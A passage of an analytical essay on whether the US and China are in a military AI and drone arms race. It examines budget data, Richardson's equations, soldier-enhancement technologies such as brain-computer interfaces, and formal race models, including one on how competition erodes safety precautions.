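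By October 2026 the House had passed a resolution allowing just $60 billion for this package, mostly for munitions and the cost of current conflicts, MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reported. Even that would bring the total rise to roughly 15% before inflation. Senate Republican leader John Thune told reporters it was an "open question" whether his party had the votes for a large package, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass massive defense bill*. In November President Trump was still pressing the Senate to act before Democrats took the majority, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move 'Immediately' On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*.

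The Pentagon might buy the drones even if reconciliation fails. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, quoted Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, saying that it would make trade-offs against its most expensive weapons. The drones would then add little to total spending, so Wallace's measure would show no race, even if the United States was buying autonomous weapons as fast as it could in response to China.

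China's announced defence budget rose by 7.2% in 2025, the third year in a row at that rate. This is slightly above Wallace's normal range but well below what he counted as an arms race. Foreign analysts generally think China's true spending is higher, but the total does not show how much goes to AI. The evidence therefore does not show the simultaneous abnormal growth that Wallace required. The United States may soon meet his test, but China does not meet it on its official figures, and nobody outside the Chinese government has figures good enough to replace them.

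American military spending is also not yet extraordinary relative to the economy. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls its recommended annual total the largest in American history, adjusted for inflation, but puts it at 3.22% of GDP, substantially less than the Cold War average.

The test is even harder to apply to other countries. Frenkel and colleagues list Russia, Ukraine, India, Israel and Iran among those investing in military AI. They also mention that France, Germany, Britain and Poland are rearming, but attribute this to doubts about America's commitment to NATO, which is a different motive from keeping up with another country's AI.

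### Richardson's equations

A growth rate does not explain why a budget is growing. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, wrote a pair of equations that keep the possible reasons apart:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is country A's level of arms and y is country B's, measured for example by annual spending. The terms dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change over time. The other terms work as follows:

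- **ky and lx** are each country's reaction to its rival. The larger k is, the more A adds in response to each unit of B's arms, and l does the same for B.
- **−ax and −by** are the drag of each country's own spending. Arms cost money that voters and finance ministers want for other things, and the pressure grows with the bill. The numbers a and b set its strength.
- **g and h** are whatever pushes each country to arm regardless of what the other has. Richardson had grievances in mind, and a negative value stands for goodwill. A defence company's lobbying could go here too.

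Suppose that k and l are 0.9 and that a, b, g and h are all 1. Spending stops changing when both rates are zero. The two countries are identical, so x equals y, and the first equation becomes

0 = 0.9x − x + 1

which gives x = 10. Each country settles at 10. If either goes above that, the drag outweighs the reaction and brings it back.

Now raise k and l to 1.1 and leave everything else alone. When the countries are level, x grows at a rate of 0.1x + 1, which is positive however large x is. More arms on one side lead to more on the other, and the drag never catches up. If both countries start from zero and time is in years, the two cases look like this:

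| Year | Each country's arms, k = l = 0.9 | Each country's arms, k = l = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 190.9 |

When g and h are positive, spending levels off if ab is greater than kl and grows without limit if kl is greater. In the first case kl is 0.81, and in the second it is 1.21, while ab is 1 in both. A modest increase in how strongly governments react can therefore make spending grow without limit.

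The runaway and stable cases are hardest to tell apart in the early years. Between years 5 and 6, arms grow by about 27% in the runaway case and about 15% in the stable one, and Wallace would count both as abnormal growth. So one huge American budget request isn't enough to tell which path the world is on.

The level of spending also can't show how much of it is a reaction to a rival. If k and l were zero in the first case, each country would settle at 1, so rivalry accounts for 9 of the 10. But a country with k = 0 and g = 10 would also settle at 10, whatever other countries did. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by observing how one country responds when the other changes its level of arms. If B held its arms at 5, a country with k = 0.9 and g = 1 would come down to 5.5, while one with k = 0 and g = 10 would stay at 10.

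Real governments do not follow Richardson's equations mechanically, because they sign treaties, change leaders and misjudge each other. Richardson himself thought the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Other models are needed to study whether rivals also cut back on safety as they speed up.

### The parade in Beijing

The clearest recent case of one state reacting to another began with a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un watched Chinese forces display several models of drone that could fly themselves into battle alongside fighter jets. According to Frenkel and colleagues, Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for unmanned combat drones was lagging behind China's. U.S. officials then pushed defence companies to do more. In March 2026, three months ahead of schedule, Anduril began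 making drones that looked similar to the Chinese models at a factory outside Columbus, Ohio. One defence official said this was part of an effort to close the gap with China.

This is close to what Richardson meant by reaction, but the reaction may be small. The U.S. Air Force chose Anduril in April 2024 to develop a drone of this kind, and the company announced its Ohio factory in January 2025. The parade came after both decisions, so it can explain three months of hurry but not the programme itself. Earlier Chinese aircraft may well have helped to prompt the programme.

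The account of the Pentagon's thinking also rests on anonymous officials, who may have wanted more money for drones. Americans have been wrong about such gaps before. In the late 1950s many feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead. But a mistaken belief can drive a race as well as a correct one can, because the y in A's equation is A's guess about B. Frenkel and colleagues describe American, Chinese and Russian operatives studying one another's factory lines, parades and weapons deals to make that guess, though a parade reveals little about how well a drone works.

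The larger gap in the evidence is on the Chinese side. The only Chinese official in the report, the embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu, said that China had proposed international rules for military AI and wanted "a prudent and responsible attitude" to its development. His statement doesn't show whether Chinese planners built their drones because of American ones. If they did, the two countries are in the kind of loop that Wallace and Richardson had in mind. If they mainly wanted better ways to take Taiwan, the United States is reacting to China, but China is reacting little in return.

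### What slows the Americans down

A state that wants to race may still struggle to adopt military AI. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank Carnegie Endowment, sorts the obstacles to American adoption into eight groups: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Steckler used autonomous drones as his test case and drew on interviews and his own years as an Army aviation officer.

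Replicator, a Pentagon drone programme, ran into several of these problems at once. The Biden administration launched it in 2023, largely to answer China's advantage in numbers, and promised several thousand autonomous systems within two years. It was a fairly weak response, having delivered only hundreds by the deadline in August 2025. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's disposable drones cost less than $1,000. A committee of the armed services had picked the aircraft, and two separate offices managed the Switchblade, one for the drone and one for its munition.

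Culture can waste even more time. From 2014 the Army paired its Apache helicopters with an ageing drone called the Shadow, which took too long to launch and could not fly in weather the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. The Army continued the pairing until 2025, and it named Steckler's own squadron the Army's top aviation battalion partly because the squadron was committed to it.

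American drone-makers also have trouble with parts. The United States limits Chinese components in its weapons, and one manufacturer said that building drones at home was "literally 100 times more expensive". But the country still relies on China, its rival in any arms race, for batteries and rare earth minerals.

Some of Steckler's obstacles would remain even with full funding from Congress and no paperwork. The best object-recognition software that fits on small devices performs roughly 30% worse than its laboratory versions. Ukraine, which has strong reasons to automate, still trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Officers also have to trust the systems they receive. During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

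Hegseth told an Army conference in October 2026 that the United States would have hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems that year and millions later, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). The Army planned to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years. Ukraine deploys roughly 9,000 a day, a rate that would use up the Army's two-year supply in about 38 days.

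Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon can adopt new technology quickly. A company with perhaps fifteen employees won a contract for a cheap attack drone, LUCAS, in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat within a year. Software spreads even faster. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that image recognition had raised the number of targets American staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. Hegseth's team for waiving rules has also removed some of the bureaucracy. War on the Rocks called that work necessary but insufficient, because the Pentagon still lacks the policies, workforce and infrastructure to use AI widely.

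Steckler's study is stronger evidence against a runaway race than against any race at all, because governments can react strongly to each other and still get few weapons for their money. The delays also give diplomats some time to agree on limits. But Steckler thinks a war with China would remove most of these barriers. He also examined only the American ones. China makes most of the world's commercial drones, so its industrial barriers, at least, must be smaller.

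### Reasons that have little to do with China

American planners would probably want more drones even if China had none. The Department of War justifies its drone purchases by "lessons learned from recent conflicts", and the lesson of Ukraine is that cheap drones in huge numbers can decide battles. The LUCAS is a copy of Iran's Shahed, which Russia has fired at Ukraine in large numbers. The requested counter-drone defences would protect more than 250 sites, many of which Iran or a terrorist group could attack as easily as China could. Copying a weapon that works is different from answering a rival's latest purchase, though these lessons are not wholly separate from rivalry, because armies study other people's wars in the expectation of fighting their own.

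Domestic politics and industry also matter. The largest part of the $350 billion package, $113.1 billion, is for the defence industrial base, and the department ties it to Trump's revival of American industry. Some of that is a response to China, since it includes $48.7 billion for critical minerals, partly to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The $29.9 billion for barracks and other buildings in poor repair is harder to explain as a response to China.

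Steckler reports that venture capital for defence technology rose from $7 billion a year a decade ago to nearly $50 billion in 2025, and those investors need governments as customers. Older companies and their allies in Congress often defend existing programmes instead. Politicians of both parties lobbied for years to keep building the Littoral Combat Ship, a troubled class of warship, because thousands of jobs depended on it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI centre, thinks that newer firms such as Anduril may come to behave like the older ones and try to "buy their competition or destroy them in the halls of the White House".

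In Richardson's equations, these pressures belong in g, the term that doesn't depend on the rival's arms. If g accounts for a large part of American spending, the United States would still buy many of the drones even under a perfect agreement with China.

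## What super-soldier programmes are and whether they feed the race

Most of the money for the American buildup would go to drones, computers and factories. Much less is spent on enhancing soldiers, although the scenario depends on enhanced soldiers being part of the race.

*Augmentation Nation* (Davis, Dajee and Bhayana, 2025), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, distinguishes optimisation, which brings people up to the limit of their biology, from enhancement, which takes them past it. Most of what armed forces have fielded is optimisation. For example, a pill that lets a pilot fly as well at four in the morning as he does at noon makes him less tired but doesn't make him a super-soldier. No army is publicly known to have fielded a soldier with lasting changes to body or brain that put him beyond the human range.

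| Method | Fielded by armed forces | Tested in people | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Stimulants for tired aircrew | Other drugs, including in Chinese military universities | Automatic doses from a wearable device |
| Exoskeletons | Unpowered frames, reportedly in Russia | Powered suits for carrying loads | Full armoured combat suits |
| Wearable sensors | Body monitors on American special forces | Headphones that read brain signals | Sensors that trigger treatment by themselves |
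| Brain stimulation | None known | Small trials of training and alertness | Helmets that stimulate soldiers in combat |
| BCIs | None known | Implants, mostly in patients | Headsets that read and write for healthy soldiers |
| Gene editing | None known | Medical treatments | Soldiers with edited genes |

### Pills, suits and sensors

Drugs have the longest record of use. *All Too Quiet on the Western Neuroenhancement Front* (Kamieński, 2026) reports that American forces have used amphetamines since the Second World War and that some aircrews still have access to stimulant "go-pills". Modafinil, a milder drug for staying awake, replaced dextroamphetamine in 2017.

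Drugs are also perhaps the clearest historical example of an enhancement race. German soldiers took millions of methamphetamine tablets in 1940, and Britain began testing amphetamines partly because it had learned of this. According to the historian Nicolas Rasmussen, the Allies went on to issue amphetamines widely, although laboratory tests gave little sign that they worked better than caffeine. Germany, meanwhile, had started to restrict its own use of methamphetamine.

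Exoskeletons, frames that support or strengthen the body, have been disappointing. American special forces started work on an armoured "Iron Man" suit called TALOS in 2013. They gave up in 2019 because they had trouble powering the suit and making its parts work together, according to Small Wars Journal's *Forging the Future Soldier* (2026). The U.S. Army now hopes for a working "Warrior Suit" by 2040. China has tested powered suits for carrying supplies in places like the Himalayas, and Russia has reportedly tried its own with mine-clearing units in Syria. These are sensible uses, but helping a soldier carry supplies does little to make him a super-soldier, and the suit becomes an extra load if its battery dies.

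Wearable sensors have got further. American special forces have deployed a system called WARP, whose 25 small sensors track things such as heart rate, stress and fatigue. Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Moving at WARP Speed Toward Developing the Cyborg Soldier*, call this a first phase of merging soldiers with machines. They propose that later versions stimulate the nerves or release drugs when the readings look bad, without waiting for the wearer to decide. Their group proposed a similar monitoring network about fifteen years earlier, but the technology was not good enough. The U.S. Air Force is also studying whether headphones with electrodes can track cognitive fitness, as INSS, a research institute at America's National Defense University, noted in January 2026.

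Brain stimulation has the most interesting and most confusing evidence. In its simplest form, a device passes a weak current through the scalp. Kamieński describes a 2010 study in which trainees who received it learned to spot hidden threats, such as camouflaged bombs, twice as fast and with fewer errors. From 2016, Navy units including SEAL Team Six tried headphones that stimulate the brain and saw better marksmanship. But the trials are small, use different currents and tasks, and often contradict each other. One review that pooled earlier trials found that electrical stimulation improves working memory, and another found that it does not.

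Novices also seem to gain more from brain stimulation than experts do. It made beginner jazz musicians more creative but made experienced ones play worse. If the same were true of shooting, stimulation would help recruits and do little for elite troops.

### DARPA's headset

Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) are closest to the scenario, and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has paid for many of them. Its earlier projects mostly helped wounded veterans, for instance with prosthetic limbs wired into the nervous system. In 2018, IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Wants Brain Interfaces for Able-Bodied Warfighters* reported that officials now wanted devices for healthy soldiers. Surgery was the obstacle, because few healthy people will accept a brain operation to fly a drone slightly better.

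DARPA's Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme (N3) aimed to build devices that could read from the brain and write to it, so that a soldier could control drones or defend a computer network with his thoughts. DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) announced funding for six teams, from Battelle, Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins, PARC, Rice and Teledyne. DARPA wanted the devices in four years, which one team's leader called "an aggressive timeline", according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*.

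DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* set a target of a portable device with 16 independent channels inside 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue, able to read and write within 50 milliseconds. A cube of that volume is about 2.5 millimetres on each side and holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. Even if the device had met the target, each channel would have covered thousands of neurons, though soldiers could have worn several devices at once. Meeting the target would still have been a remarkable feat, because the skull scatters and weakens every kind of signal the teams hoped to use.

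Battelle reached the second phase of N3 with tiny particles that turn magnetic energy into electrical energy next to a neuron. A partner on the project said the first phase had demonstrated the main physics, including activating neurons without contact. Writing information to the brain was still a goal for the second phase. DARPA now lists the programme as complete and gives no results on its page. A team may have succeeded in secret, but there is no public sign of a headset that meets the target, and several of the teams had good reason to advertise one.

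### What China is known to have done

In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the American director of national intelligence, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that China had carried out human testing on members of its army in the hope of developing soldiers with "biologically enhanced capabilities". He cited American intelligence but published none of it. The Chinese government rejected his article. Ratcliffe had access to secret intelligence, but he was also making a political case that China was the greatest threat to America, so his claim is only an allegation.

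Ratcliffe's claim is also vague enough to cover very different things. It would be true if Chinese doctors had given soldiers an experimental stimulant, but by that standard it would also be true of the United States. Davis and colleagues list drug trials at Chinese military medical universities, and Ratcliffe might have meant only those. If he meant gene-edited soldiers, no public evidence supports the claim.

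The gene-editing work that people usually cite does not involve soldiers. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to protect them from HIV. He worked at a civilian university, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Davis and colleagues take the case as a sign of permissive oversight, which is partly fair, but the prison sentence counts against it. Small Wars Journal describes a Chinese military experiment that put a gene from the tardigrade, an extremely hardy microscopic animal, into human embryonic stem cells to help them resist radiation. That experiment was done on cells in a dish and is a very long way from producing a modified soldier.

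There is better evidence of interest in brain-computer interfaces. Kamieński reports that China's National University of Defense Technology has explored using them to team people with machines, and that a "military brain project" runs alongside the civilian China Brain Project of 2016. He thinks these programmes have "likely not reached deployment". Their size is hard to judge. Davis and colleagues put the civilian project's budget at anywhere from $0.5 billion to $7 billion.

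Davis and colleagues are more alarmed than this evidence justifies. They base their claim that China could lead the world in biological enhancement by 2030 on a 2019 post on a U.S. Army blog. For the perception that ethics does not hold China back, they cite a *Taipei Times* editorial, "China's 'Super Soldier' Research", which appeared about a week after Ratcliffe's article and was presumably a response to it. A reader who counts Ratcliffe, the editorial and the Harvard report as separate warnings may be counting one unpublished intelligence claim several times.

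### British, German and French positions

European governments have been more open about their thinking. In May 2021 the British defence ministry and the German armed forces published a joint study that treats "the person as a platform", something to upgrade like a ship or an aircraft. It warned that countries might have to develop augmentation or lose influence and security to those that did. This is the security dilemma, described by two governments that have no known super-soldier programme. But the study explored possibilities and did not set policy, and neither country has announced that it will fit its soldiers with implants.

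In 2020 an ethics committee at France's armed forces ministry accepted research into enhancing soldiers but recommended limits. Davis and colleagues quote two of them: the French military must prohibit any cognitive augmentation that would affect a soldier's free will in firing, and any augmentation that could lead a soldier to overstep his disciplinary obligations. Florence Parly, the minister at the time, summed up her position as yes to Iron Man's armour and no to Spider-Man's mutation. She added that not everyone shared French scruples and that France had to prepare for that.

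The first French limit would rule out the soldiers in the scenario. It would be harder to apply to a device that calms a nervous sentry, because his nervousness is part of how he decides whether to fire.

### Inside a closed loop

Doctors already use closed-loop implants for epilepsy. The device watches for the electrical signs of a seizure and stimulates the brain to stop it. An AI-assisted BCI for healthy soldiers would work on the same principle but aim at attention, stress or fatigue. Suppose a drone operator wears one during a night shift:

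1. **Record.** Sensors pick up electrical activity from her brain. From outside the skull they get a blurred signal that averages over millions of cells or more.
2. **Decode.** An AI model compares the signal with earlier examples and estimates her mental state. It might give an 80% probability that she is overloaded.
3. **Decide.** Software compares the estimate with a target that somebody has set, and chooses whether to act, where and how strongly.
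4. **Stimulate.** The device sends current, magnetic pulses or ultrasound into part of her brain. Then it records again to see what changed.

Recording a soldier's brain signals does not by itself steer her, though her commander might treat her differently after seeing the data. Decoding the signals can go wrong, because a soldier who hesitates when the people on her screen look like farmers may produce much the same signal as one who is tired. Steering begins with the decision whether to stimulate her brain, which depends on someone's definition of a good state of mind, and the stimulation puts that decision into effect. If the software's target is a short reaction time, it may learn to suppress hesitation in general, including the hesitation that would have saved the farmers, even if nobody intends this.

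In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, Kamienski compares the effect to autocorrect, which fixes typing errors and sometimes changes what the writer meant. He points out that the wearer would usually not feel the device working, though she would feel coffee or a stimulant. This would make it hard for her to object to a correction.

How much power such a device has over its wearer depends on what it does to her:

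- **Advising** means giving her information that she can ignore. This needs no implant, and ordinary software does it every day. People ignore it less than they should, though. In an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave that Kamienski cites, participants followed wrong advice from an AI nearly 80% of the time.
- **Influencing** means changing her alertness, mood or appetite for risk while she still chooses what to do. Researchers have demonstrated this in laboratories, if not reliably. In one study of active-duty soldiers, electrical stimulation improved attention, reaction time and accuracy but also made them take more risks.
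- **Controlling** means choosing her action for her. A magnetic pulse over the right part of the brain can make a finger twitch, but nobody has shown that a device can make a person carry out a complicated act, let alone want to.

Influencing a brain is easier than controlling it, partly because scientists do not know the code that neurons use to communicate, or even whether all brains use the same one, as Jolivet (2025) explains in *The Future Interface of Neurotechnologies, Security and Drone Warfare*. Stimulation makes a region more active, and that region may contain millions or billions of cells. Jolivet, a computational neuroscientist, considers reading the brain to control a device much easier and better established than writing information to it in any meaningful way, which he calls "a distant prospect".

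Davis and colleagues repeat another author's scenario in which a hacker takes over a soldier's implant and controls his actions. With present knowledge, a hacker could more easily injure the soldier than control him. Jolivet notes that brain implants will probably communicate wirelessly, that software may set some of their safety limits, and that too much current can kill neurons. A hacker who wanted a soldier to shoot the wrong people could also display false targets on his augmented-reality goggles. Similarly, the scenario's AI could use a screen to show the soldier which targets it had picked. Only dulling his fear would require a device on or in the head, and the best available device might make him bolder or have no effect.

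### Whether enhancement helps people supervise machines

The most serious argument for enhancement is about safety. As automated weapons get faster, the people who are supposed to supervise them may become too slow to intervene. If stimulation, drugs or BCIs could speed people up, armed forces could keep them involved for longer. Kamieński also points out that sleep deprivation already causes errors and fatal accidents, which a safe way to restore alertness might prevent.

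Favaro and Schwarz (2022), in *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk*, apply the idea to the hardest case, a nuclear launch. The United States can launch a land-based nuclear missile within five minutes of the president's decision, and a submarine-based one within fifteen. They imagine brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) at three points in the process. The officer who reads the warning could use one. Before the president decides, a BCI could give a military adviser recommendations from an AI system. After the decision, networked launch crews could use BCIs to receive and authenticate the order faster.

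In 1983 that officer was Stanislav Petrov. A Soviet satellite system showed American missiles on their way and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm; the system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to strike, though within minutes and relying on his report, so Favaro and Schwarz go too far when they write that reporting one would have led to a nuclear strike. They ask whether Petrov would have had time to doubt the warning if it had arrived directly in his brain. He might not even have been able to tell the machine's judgment from his own.

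No existing device could put a warning into Petrov's head in a form that he could mistake for a thought. That would require the kind of writing to the brain that Jolivet calls distant. Favaro and Schwarz accept that widespread augmentation is some way off and that people should be sceptical of the hype. But the risk they describe can arise without a BCI, as in Horowitz's worry about generals and their dashboards.

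They also argue the opposite, which is easier to believe. Missile crews on long alerts have reported hallucinations, slowed movements and lapses in vigilance. A sensor that detected these signs could alert a commander to relieve the crew. This would help ensure that the officers on duty were fit to make decisions, without altering their judgment.

The two arguments mostly concern different enhancements. Rested supervisors make better decisions, and there is decent evidence that drugs and perhaps stimulation can restore a tired person's alertness. There is much less evidence that anything can make a rested expert think faster without a drawback. The study in which soldiers took more risks suggests one possible drawback.

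Even a real gain from enhancement would do little to help people supervise fast machines. If a swarm proposes 30 attacks a minute and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to check each one properly, he can check three a minute, or 10%. An enhancement that made him 20% faster would raise that to 3.6, or 12%. The other 88% would go ahead unchecked or have to wait. Armed forces could improve supervision far more by adding supervisors or slowing the swarm.

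The effect of faster thinking also depends on how the saved time is used. If a BCI shortened a nuclear conference by a minute, the president could use that minute to ask whether the radar was faulty. But planners might shorten the procedure by a minute, and the president would then need the BCI just to keep up. A government that feared falling behind would be tempted to do this.

### Consent and removal

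A soldier can't hand back a drug, an implant or an edited gene as he can a rifle, and he must decide whether to accept it while working for an organisation that expects him to obey. Davis and colleagues worry that refusing could hold back a soldier's career. Kamieński wants clear ways to opt out without that penalty, but a rule against punishing people who refuse doesn't help much if the best assignments go to people who accept. The problem is worse for conscripts, who did not choose to serve either.

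A soldier can also agree to wear a closed-loop device without knowing what it is doing to her from moment to moment, so her consent hardly covers each adjustment. She might not know who sees the recordings either. Davis and colleagues ask whether a commander reviewing her performance could use signs that she hesitated before a lethal decision, and American law is unclear on this.

Enhancements that stay outside the body are the easiest to remove. A soldier can take off a headset. A doctor can taper a drug, though the army that prescribed it may no longer be there to pay for this. Surgeons can remove many implants, always at some risk, but they cannot remove a gene edit. It is also unclear whether the government still owns an implant after a soldier leaves, and the army might want a brain implant back from a veteran who wants to keep it.

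Civilian medicine shows what can happen when nobody plans long-term support for implants. The American company Second Sight sold a retinal implant called the Argus II, which gave some blind people limited vision. It stopped supporting the device around 2020, leaving more than 350 people with obsolete hardware in their eyes. They had not agreed to this when they consented to the operation. A soldier with a discontinued brain implant would be in the same position, and the details of his device might also be classified.

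Racing could make all of this worse, because long-term studies take years and competitors have reason not to wait for them. Gielas, in *Soldier Enhancement through Brain–Computer Interfaces*, warns against premature military use on both safety and security grounds. Even the mildest methods raise substantial safety doubts. Most brain stimulation experiments last only a few sessions, so nobody knows what years of regular use would do.

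### Klerx's model of an enhancement race

Klerx (2025), in *Outlook into the future of warfare with innovation race regarding human enhancement*, offers a rare formal model of the subject, published by Austria's National Defence Academy. It has two players, A and B, which are rival powers or coalitions. In each period a player puts a share x of its budget into AI and a share y into human enhancement, with x + y no greater than 1. Progress accumulates from one period to the next. In the version with a single period, A's payoff is

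U = α × [A leads in AI] + β × [A leads in enhancement] − C

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A lead counts only if it exceeds a threshold. α is the value of leading in AI, β is the value of leading in enhancement, and C is the cost of A's investment. B's payoff is the same with A and B swapped.

Klerx discusses possible Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, without putting numbers into the model or solving it. The players might randomise, or both might spend heavily on whichever field seems more valuable. He concludes that mutual fear can lead both to over-invest, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and that repeated play could allow them to agree to hold back.

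That conclusion does not follow from the payoff he wrote down. Suppose that progress equals investment, that players invest in tenths of their budget, and that a lead counts only if it is greater than 0.5. Let leading in AI be worth 4, leading in enhancement be worth 2, and spending the whole budget cost 1. If B puts 0.6 into AI and A puts 0.6 into enhancement, B leads in AI and gets 4 − 0.6 = 3.4, while A leads in enhancement and gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Taking the lead in the other's field would require investing at least 1.2, more than either has. So neither can gain by changing its investments, and each leaves 0.4 of its budget unspent.

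This happens because the payoff contains no penalty for falling behind, so A doesn't mind that B leads in AI. Real governments mind very much, and that drives the security dilemma. If a player also loses whatever its rival's lead is worth, the peaceful division breaks down. The table shows what happens when the players take turns, each choosing its best reply to the other's current budget.

| Step | A: AI, enhancement | B: AI, enhancement | Total spent |
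|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0.6 | 0.6, 0 | 1.2 |
| A replies | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.6, 0 | 1.3 |
| B replies | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.1 | 1.5 |
| A replies | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.1 | 1.7 |
| B replies | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.9 |
| A replies | 0.3, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.3 |

Spending climbs from 1.2 to 1.9, close to the maximum of 2, and neither side becomes safer. So Klerx's conclusion is reasonable once the model includes fear. But with these numbers, enhancement is part of the race only until money gets tight. In the last step, A can no longer afford to compete in both fields, so it drops enhancement completely and spends its money on cancelling B's lead in AI, which is worth twice as much as a lead in enhancement.

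The result would reverse if leading in enhancement were worth more than leading in AI, so it depends on α and β, which Klerx's model doesn't estimate. The model also treats the two fields as similar, each with a threshold beyond which a country gains a significant military advantage. That is plausible for AI, at least for software that an army can copy to a million drones. But an enhancement has to work on one body at a time, and bodies respond differently, so it is hard to say what a decisive lead in a drug like modafinil would mean.

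Klerx also thinks it realistic to assume that returns to investment in both fields increase exponentially, but TALOS and N3 look more like projects in which physical limits kept extra money from helping. He warns that racing could produce unsafe systems, but his model cannot show that racing lowers safety, because it includes accidents only as an unspecified part of C and gives haste no separate effect on risk.

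### A small part of the race

Several authors say that an enhancement race has begun or soon will. Small Wars Journal describes a global race, and its separate summary (2026) of a United Nations dialogue on neurotechnology lists gaps between enhanced and unenhanced forces among the possible causes of escalation. Davis and colleagues expect the United States to feel pressure if China seems to be leaping ahead. They add that such a race could extend to military AI, since a country facing enhanced soldiers might respond with more autonomous weapons instead of enhancing its own soldiers.

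Spending suggests that super-soldier programmes do little to feed the race. According to Davis and colleagues, the Pentagon requested $1.3 billion for biotechnology in fiscal year 2023, and much of biotechnology has nothing to do with enhancing soldiers. The 2027 request for drones and counter-drone defences is about forty times as large. DARPA spent less than 4% of its 2024 budget on biotechnology research, and the United States has no single programme for enhancement. China may be spending more, but nobody outside the country has shown that it is.

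Kamieński's article is probably the best evidence that no race is under way, although he wrote it to start something like one. He complains that soldiers still do not use brain stimulation in the field after decades of promising experiments, and he urges the United States and its allies to speed up before China overtakes them. He would not need to urge this if the United States were already racing. His reasoning could still lead a government to race against a programme that does not exist, because he accepts that China has probably not deployed anything but argues that the uncertainty itself justifies Western effort.

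Technology may also make enhancement less useful. Jolivet expects brain interfaces to matter for drones that fight on land, but doubts they will matter much at sea or in the air, where even fairly simple AI can handle the mostly empty surroundings. He thinks direct human control may peak with the drone pilot in goggles before swarms take over. The less an army relies on drone pilots, the less reason it has to give them brain implants. He mentions one exception, a crew member in a fighter jet who directs several escort drones, and researchers are exploring brain interfaces for that job.

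Enhancement is currently a minor part of the military AI race, and results from rivalry more than it causes it. A cheap method that made ordinary soldiers clearly better in the field could change that quickly. Amphetamines did so in 1940 simply because people believed they worked. An implant would spread more slowly, because each one needs a surgeon and a willing soldier.

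## What models of races say about safety

Two governments could arm against each other as fast as possible and still test every weapon properly. Richardson's equations and Klerx's model can't rule this out, but in other models each competitor chooses how careful to be. Most of those models were designed with AI companies or research teams in mind, so some of their results apply to armies better than others.

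### Racing to the precipice

The best-known of these models comes from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. A team could be a company or a state. The rules are short:

- Capability, c, is how good a team is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
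- Safety, s, is the team's own choice, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety.
- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. It then builds a working AI with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

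At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster. (Some enemies might hate each other so much that they would prefer the disaster, but Armstrong and colleagues leave that case out.)

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that skips every precaution gains one point, which will rarely decide the race if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but nearly always will if they range from 0 to 0.5. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets µ as the average difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

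The easiest case to work out has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the other team must make up the gap by being less careful, so it has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ. That is also roughly what it gets from winning, since it succeeds only if it avoids a disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It therefore overtakes if

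s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without tempting its rival to do this, so it chooses

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

which is the formula in the paper. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance is 60%. To check the second figure, the rival would have to go just below 0.2 to overtake, which is worth 0.2 to it, and letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, which is the same. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can afford to be completely safe.

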